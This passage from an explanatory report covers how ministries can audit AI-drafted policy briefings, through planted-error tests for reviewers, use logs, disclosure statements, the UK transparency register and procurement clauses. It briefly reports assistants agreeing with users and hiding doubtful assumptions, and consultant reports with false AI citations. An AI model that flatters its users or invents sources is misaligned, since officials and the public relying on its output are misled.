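A ministry can test how well its reviewers catch errors by putting known errors into a draft and counting how many they find. The errors should resemble the tool's real ones, such as a missing soil type, a phosphorus result reported as nitrate, or a real trial cited for something it didn't study. Some should make strips look better than they are and others worse, because reviewers may be more likely to accept output that fits what they already believe (selective adherence).

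One briefing is too small a sample to show how well reviewers detect errors. If a reviewer finds three of six planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 12% to 88%. If reviewers find 20 of 40 over several briefings, the range narrows to about 34% to 66%. The team should also count the sound claims that reviewers wrongly reject, as in tests of the tool itself.

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch helps to estimate how many real errors they missed. If they catch 50% of the planted errors and find three real ones, this suggests that about three more real errors remain. The number will be higher if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if reviewers work harder because they know about the test.

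Staff should know that the ministry plants errors in briefings to test its checkers, and the ministry should use the results to improve the process rather than to punish individuals. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the briefing goes out. Using old briefings that nobody will send is safer.

### Time for checking

Checking 50 citations at four minutes each takes 200 minutes, and the second reviewer's 22 citations take another 88. Any estimate of the time the tool saves must account for these 288 minutes.

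Suppose the team used to need 600 minutes to write such a briefing by hand, and now needs 60 minutes to prompt the tool and edit its draft. The tool then saves 540 minutes before checking and 252 after it. If each check takes ten minutes, about as long as Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed per sentence, the checks alone take 720 minutes, and the team spends 180 minutes more than it did writing by hand. A briefing written by hand also needs some checking, which a fair comparison would count.

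Checking is easy to cut when a deadline approaches, because a briefing looks the same whether or not anyone has opened its sources. Many participants in the PaperTrail experiment said they were short of time. The ministry can set aside time for the check before anyone asks the tool a question. If the minister needs the briefing sooner, it is better to shorten the briefing than the check, since half as many citations take half as long to check.

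### Decisions with delayed or contested outcomes

Even a fully checked briefing may rest on an assumption that can't yet be checked against any source. The ministry might wait five years to learn whether compulsory strips worked, and farmers and water companies might still disagree about why. Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, argues that in such cases people should judge a decision by its premises, because the outcome will be known too late to help. An assistant that tends to agree with its user makes this harder, since it can leave a doubtful assumption hidden in a fluent recommendation.

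Jain proposes that software keep a list of the premises that justify a decision and give each one a status: draft, contested, committed or rejected. A premise becomes committed only when the evidence meets a standard that experts have set. The software blocks any decision that depends on a draft or contested premise. An expert can override the block, but the software records the risk.

In the invented case, the list might look like this:

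| Premise | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Strips reduce nitrate on sandy soils | Committed | Already meets the hydrologists' standard |
| Strips also work on clay farms with drainage pipes | Contested | Measurements on several such farms |
| Farmers will keep the strips for at least five years | Draft | Interviews, and records from earlier schemes |
| Cleaner streams justify the cost to farmers | Contested | A political decision, which more data cannot replace |

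The kind of disagreement determines what to do next. People who disagree about a goal have to reconsider it, those who disagree about cause and effect have to investigate, and those who disagree about how much evidence is enough have to negotiate a standard. The software should suggest an investigation only if the answer could change the decision and is worth the cost. For example, it should suggest measuring nitrate on piped clay farms if the ministry would exempt those farms after a bad result.

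Jain illustrates the idea with a physics teacher and reports no experiment. He predicts that people would reach equally good decisions sooner and would wrongly accept or override advice less often, but this is untested. The proposal also leaves open how to represent conflicts that the parties cannot resolve. Pressing an override button could become a habit, just like approving requests at European XFEL. The block applies only to premises on the list, so it cannot catch an assumption that nobody thought to write down. In the invented case, someone who knows the farms would first have to raise the question of drainage pipes.

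## Recording and publishing how the tool was used

An outsider who reads the invented briefing on stream strips can't tell that an analyst opened all 50 citations or that a hydrologist asked about drainage pipes. A farmer who wants to dispute the 40% figure needs to know how the tool works, what it did this time, and what people then changed. Providing that information requires three separate records: documentation of the tool, a log of each use, and a statement in the briefing.

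### What each record should contain

| | Tool documentation | Use log | Statement in the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The tool in general | One use of the tool | The tool's part in this text |
| Contents | Permitted tasks, document collection and its date, models, rules for selecting studies, test results, known faults, responsible official | Every prompt and answer, retrieved passages, the draft and final text, corrections, names of checkers | Tasks the tool did, what people checked and changed, main gaps, responsible official, links to the other two records |
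| Update | With each new version | With each use | With each publication |
| Readers | Anyone | Reviewers and auditors, and the public where possible | Everyone who reads the briefing |

The farmer would start with the statement, which gives the log's number. The log would show that the 40% figure came from a passage about nine farms on sandy soils. The documentation might show that the tool searches only journals, which would explain why the briefing omits an agency's report on a failed trial. Without the log, the farmer would know which tool the ministry used and who approved the briefing, but not where the figure came from.

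The log should include abandoned attempts as well as the technical details needed to trace an answer. AlgorithmWatch asked an LLM to rate an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The LLM rated it 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to a university's economic institute, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. An analyst could therefore try several versions of a prompt and keep the most convenient answer, and a log of only the final attempt would not show this.

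### A model statement

The ministry in the invented case could print this statement, which is also invented, at the front of its briefing:

> On 14 September 2026, the ministry used StreamSearch 3.2, an AI tool, to find studies and write the first draft of this briefing. An analyst checked all 50 citations in the draft against their sources and corrected or removed six. The analyst also rewrote four claims and deleted two because their sources did not fully support them. A hydrologist who had not worked on the draft rechecked 22 citations and rated the certainty of the evidence. The tool found 45 of the 60 studies that experts had listed, and the team added the other 15. The main finding comes from farms on sandy soils and may not apply to clay farms with drainage pipes. The tool did not recommend a policy. The head of water policy is responsible for this briefing. The ministry publishes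 the tool's documentation on its website and will keep log 2026-118 for ten years.

An auditor could check most of these sentences against the log, which would be impossible with a label such as "AI-assisted, human-reviewed". AlgorithmWatch asks what readers are supposed to do with such labels, and argues that just making readers aware of AI is not a safeguard.

AlgorithmWatch's report ends with a transparency note. One author used generative AI for research, developing arguments and writing, while the other used it only at the end to look for problems and omissions. The note also identifies who settled disagreements about framing. It is more useful than a label, but it leaves out which model helped with the writing and which passages it affected.

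### The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The UK government has a standard template for documenting tools and publishes the completed records online. Each record has a short summary, followed by details of the tool's owner, its role in decisions, its models and data, and its risks. The government launched the template in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024.

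The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record of a tool if it interacts directly with the public or has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". The policy limits the second condition to operational decisions about particular people, organisations or groups. Models that support broad policy-making are usually outside the scope, and so is an official's occasional use of a chatbot to summarise meetings.

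A tool that summarises the public's responses to a consultation is within scope. If the invented ministry used one tool to summarise farmers' letters about stream strips and another to summarise the field trials, it would have to publish a record for the first but probably not for the second, even though both summaries could influence the same regulation. Departments may also publish records voluntarily.

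#### Compliance over time

Few public bodies published records while the standard was voluntary. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 published records by May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, which leaves six from the first two and a half years.

The mandate did not produce records immediately. Elena Hess-Rheingans, whose job was to get departments to adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records", so her team developed a plan to work with departments. In February 2025, PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported almost 30 new records in two months and a change to digital spending rules requiring departments to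 comply with the standard.

The government then promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government met this target and had published 125 records by spring 2026. The target excluded agencies and other public bodies outside the departments. It also relied on departments to identify their own tools, so meeting it doesn't show that the register is complete.

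GOV.UK's technical page *Document type* listed 155 record pages in June 2026, while the consultancy Tesseract counted 136 records from 73 public bodies in *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*. The counts may differ because they were made at different times or cover different things. Both of these later counts are more than double the May 2025 total.

#### Records for tools that inform policy

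The records that come closest to describing a policy-evidence tool are about chatbots for officials. HM Treasury's *HMT* covers HERMeS, a RAG chatbot that searches the Treasury's internal documents. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) record covers a tool that answers questions about documents the department's staff upload. Neither tool is designed specifically to review research for policy.

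DBT has also tested a tool for that purpose. DBT's *Transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a trial in which users praised the tool's summaries, and says their feedback will help the department decide whether to introduce it more widely. The tool doesn't appear to have a transparency record, but it may not need one, because the policy doesn't cover most support for broad policy-making.

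### What two UK records leave out

Redbox was a chatbot that officials used to summarise documents and draft text. In its record of the tool, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) says there is "no decision making process integration" because users decide what to do with the answers. But it also lists help with "decision-making and policy development" among the tool's benefits. The record doesn't show how often the answers ended up in advice to ministers, or whether anyone checked them first.

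The Redbox record names the models but gives no error rates, on the grounds that the tool's purpose is to provide access to models, not to evaluate them. Most of the responsibility for checking answers therefore falls on the individual official, who sees a reminder below each one that LLMs make mistakes.

The record also went out of date. It lists about 2,000 users in February 2025, whereas AlgorithmWatch cites more than 6,000 that summer. By October, Think Digital Partners' *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reported that development had stopped. Dennen and Chernbumroong's *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (2026) dates the original code's retirement to December 2025. The policy requires departments to mark retired tools as "Retired", but in February 2026 the record still described Redbox as a pilot.

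The record for Consult, which sorts consultation responses by theme, is much more informative. DSIT describes each processing step, and its developers have published the code. They also tested the tool against two policy advisers, who each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions. They treated a senior adviser's labels as the correct answers. Consult matched those labels 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the two advisers. Outsiders can see that the tool was slightly worse than the advisers at identifying themes, although it was far quicker.

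But the Consult record was also out of date. In May 2026 it still described the tool as not yet in use, although Think Digital Partners had listed several real uses the previous October. It also omitted newer, better test results, which appear in the UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. On responses to the Independent Water Commission, Consult had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers.

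Published test results are uncommon in other areas too. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) maps 45 tools in use or development in the UK's justice system and finds public evaluations for only a small minority.

### Registers and influence on decisions

AlgorithmWatch studied government sources in Germany, Switzerland and the UK. It could easily learn which tools existed, but the registers and reports gave only "a limited picture" of how those tools influence decisions. It presents this finding as preliminary, not as the result of a systematic review. The Redbox record supports the finding. Officials could use Redbox to shorten a speech or to compare policy options, and one record per tool can't show which they did.

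Freedom of information requests have filled little of this gap. *New Scientist* obtained seven prompts that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had given ChatGPT, including one about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". Even a full list of prompts would not show whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

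Logs of the tool's use could provide better evidence of its influence if officials also recorded their view before consulting it. In the invented case, the log might show that the team had planned to pay only farmers on sandy soils but extended the payments to all farms after reading the tool's draft. That wouldn't prove the draft caused the change, but an auditor would know which change to investigate.

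AlgorithmWatch warns that several officials may appear to agree independently when a chatbot has given them all similar answers. Comparing their logs could reveal this overlap, which could not be seen in any single log. If the hydrologist, the analyst and the policy lead had each asked the same tool about stream strips, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

### The OECD's documentation of its AI Policy Toolkit

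The OECD's toolkit helps governments find examples of AI policies in other countries. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* documents it in far more detail than a typical UK record:

- *Sources.* The tool searches 2,297 policy initiatives and 1,091 related documents from more than 80 jurisdictions, as well as 1,808 OECD reports and 58 blog posts.
- *Models.* The documentation names the models used for each task, such as labelling documents and answering questions.
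- *Selection.* Three LLM judges assess whether each retrieved document addresses the policy topic. A document passes automatically if at least two say yes with enough confidence. If all three say no, the tool drops it. Analysts review the uncertain cases.
- *Limits on results.* The tool considers up to 50 candidates for each topic and region, and shows no more than ten in its global view or three in a regional view.
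- *Human changes.* The OECD logs every manual edit, and records separately the cases in which an analyst overruled most of the judges.

Users then ask questions about one document at a time, and the tool shows each answer beside the relevant pages, with the supporting passages marked. The OECD chose this design because summaries of several documents can hide context and are harder to check.

The documentation also discloses several weaknesses. Nobody has yet calibrated the LLM judges against a fixed set of human labels, and the developers did no formal end-to-end testing with users before the first release. Governments submit the policy examples, and the OECD does not check whether the policies worked. A ministry that found a policy that looks successful would still need evidence of its effects.

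An outsider could not fully check the tool from this documentation. The documentation lists the quality measures, including how faithful the answers are to their sources, but gives no results. It doesn't reproduce the prompts that define each policy topic, and the OECD withholds the similarity threshold for the first search, partly because readers might mistake the score for a percentage of relevance. The documentation gives two update schedules for OECD reports, monthly in one place and twice a year in another, so users can't tell which recent reports the tool could have found.

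### Newfoundland and Labrador's disclosure clause

Much policy evidence comes from consultants, so a ministry's own logs may not cover the work behind it. After the Deloitte case, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador changed its tender documents. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* quotes the provincial template and form, and The Canadian Press confirms that the province made the change. iAfrica instead attributes it to "the Canadian government".

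The province updated its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after The Independent reported the false citations. It introduced revised tender templates and forms on 15 January 2026. Bidders must now declare "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning" in producing the work. The province can assess the risks before or after it awards a contract, and suppliers must switch off AI functions on request. The procurement minister, Barry Petten, said the province may also reject or change a supplier's planned use of AI and audit how the supplier uses it.

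The tender clause made existing rules part of the purchasing process. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (April 2025) already applied to consultants and vendors. But The Canadian Press obtained Deloitte's 2023 contract and found no provisions on AI.

Alberta asks companies to document their use of AI in case of an audit, while Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia told The Canadian Press they had no such provisions. In the UK, buyers "may wish to" ask suppliers to declare AI use, according to the government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement*.

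The clause covers only what a supplier intends to do. Plans change during a project, so the ministry should also require a log and a final statement with the finished report. The clause also applies only to suppliers. Another report for the province, a ten-year education plan, also contained false citations, and its authors said the errors probably arose inside the government after they had submitted their draft.

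### Objections to publishing these records

#### Confidential advice

Officials need to discuss options with ministers in private, and a log of prompts could reveal proposals that a minister rejected. This is a good reason not to publish every log immediately, but it doesn't apply to documentation of the tool, which contains no advice. The UK policy suggests a useful test for its records, which is that departments should publish whatever they would release in reply to a freedom of information request for the full version.

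The ministry could give the assurer and auditors immediate access to the log and publish what it can after announcing the decision. Redbox protected confidentiality differently, by storing data for only 30 days and closing it even to administrators, so nobody could use the data to investigate a disputed figure six months later. Keeping a log for longer may lead some officials to use private chatbots instead, and restricting access reduces that risk but does not remove it.

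#### Trade secrets

Suppliers may object to revealing how their tools work. Under the UK policy, companies selling tools for decisions that affect the public should expect this level of openness, and departments should say so in the tender. Most of what an outsider needs, such as the tool's purpose, test results and document collection, reveals little about its code. A supplier's hidden instructions to the LLM may be more sensitive, but an auditor could inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

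#### Security and gaming

Detailed documentation can help people manipulate a tool. If the invented ministry published its exact ranking rules, a seed company could write leaflets to match them. Under the UK policy, departments may describe sensitive parts in general terms, and cases in which they can publish nothing should be unusual. The ministry could say that its tool favours field trials over commercial material but withhold the formula. According to the OECD, the UK government is still studying how to balance openness with security, including protection against cyber threats.

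#### Paperwork

Records take time to write, and teams may fill them in without helping anyone. A report on Australian federal agencies' AI transparency statements recommended changing the standard so that agencies could not comply "formally" without giving meaningful information, according to Region (2026). AlgorithmWatch argues that records are effective only if people use them.

The workload need not be large. A department writes one record per tool, software can create most of the log, and a statement like the one above might take 15 minutes once the checks are complete. The ministry could have an auditor check a few statements against their logs each year. If nobody has time to read the logs, the ministry should shorten them or check fewer uses more thoroughly.

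#### Loss of trust

Disclosing AI use may make readers trust a briefing less. The lower trust in the PaperTrail experiment is some reason to expect this, but participants were judging the LLM, not a ministry that had disclosed using one. Many respondents to the Pega survey expected disclosure to increase trust, though survey answers may not predict how people react to a real disclosure.

Better evidence may exist but is not yet public. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of how the UK's records affect public understanding and trust, but does not give the results. Earlier research in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* found that when people think a lot is at stake, they particularly want information before or when they encounter an algorithm. This favours a prominent statement on a briefing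 that could affect thousands of farms, while a tool that suggests search terms may need only a line in its documentation.

Lower trust is also the right response if the tool is unreliable or nobody has checked its output. The objection is stronger where the work is sound and readers trust it less just because it mentions AI. If disclosure is voluntary, careful departments that disclose their use lose trust, while others avoid this by staying silent. Requiring every department to disclose would remove the advantage of silence, if someone checked for undisclosed use.
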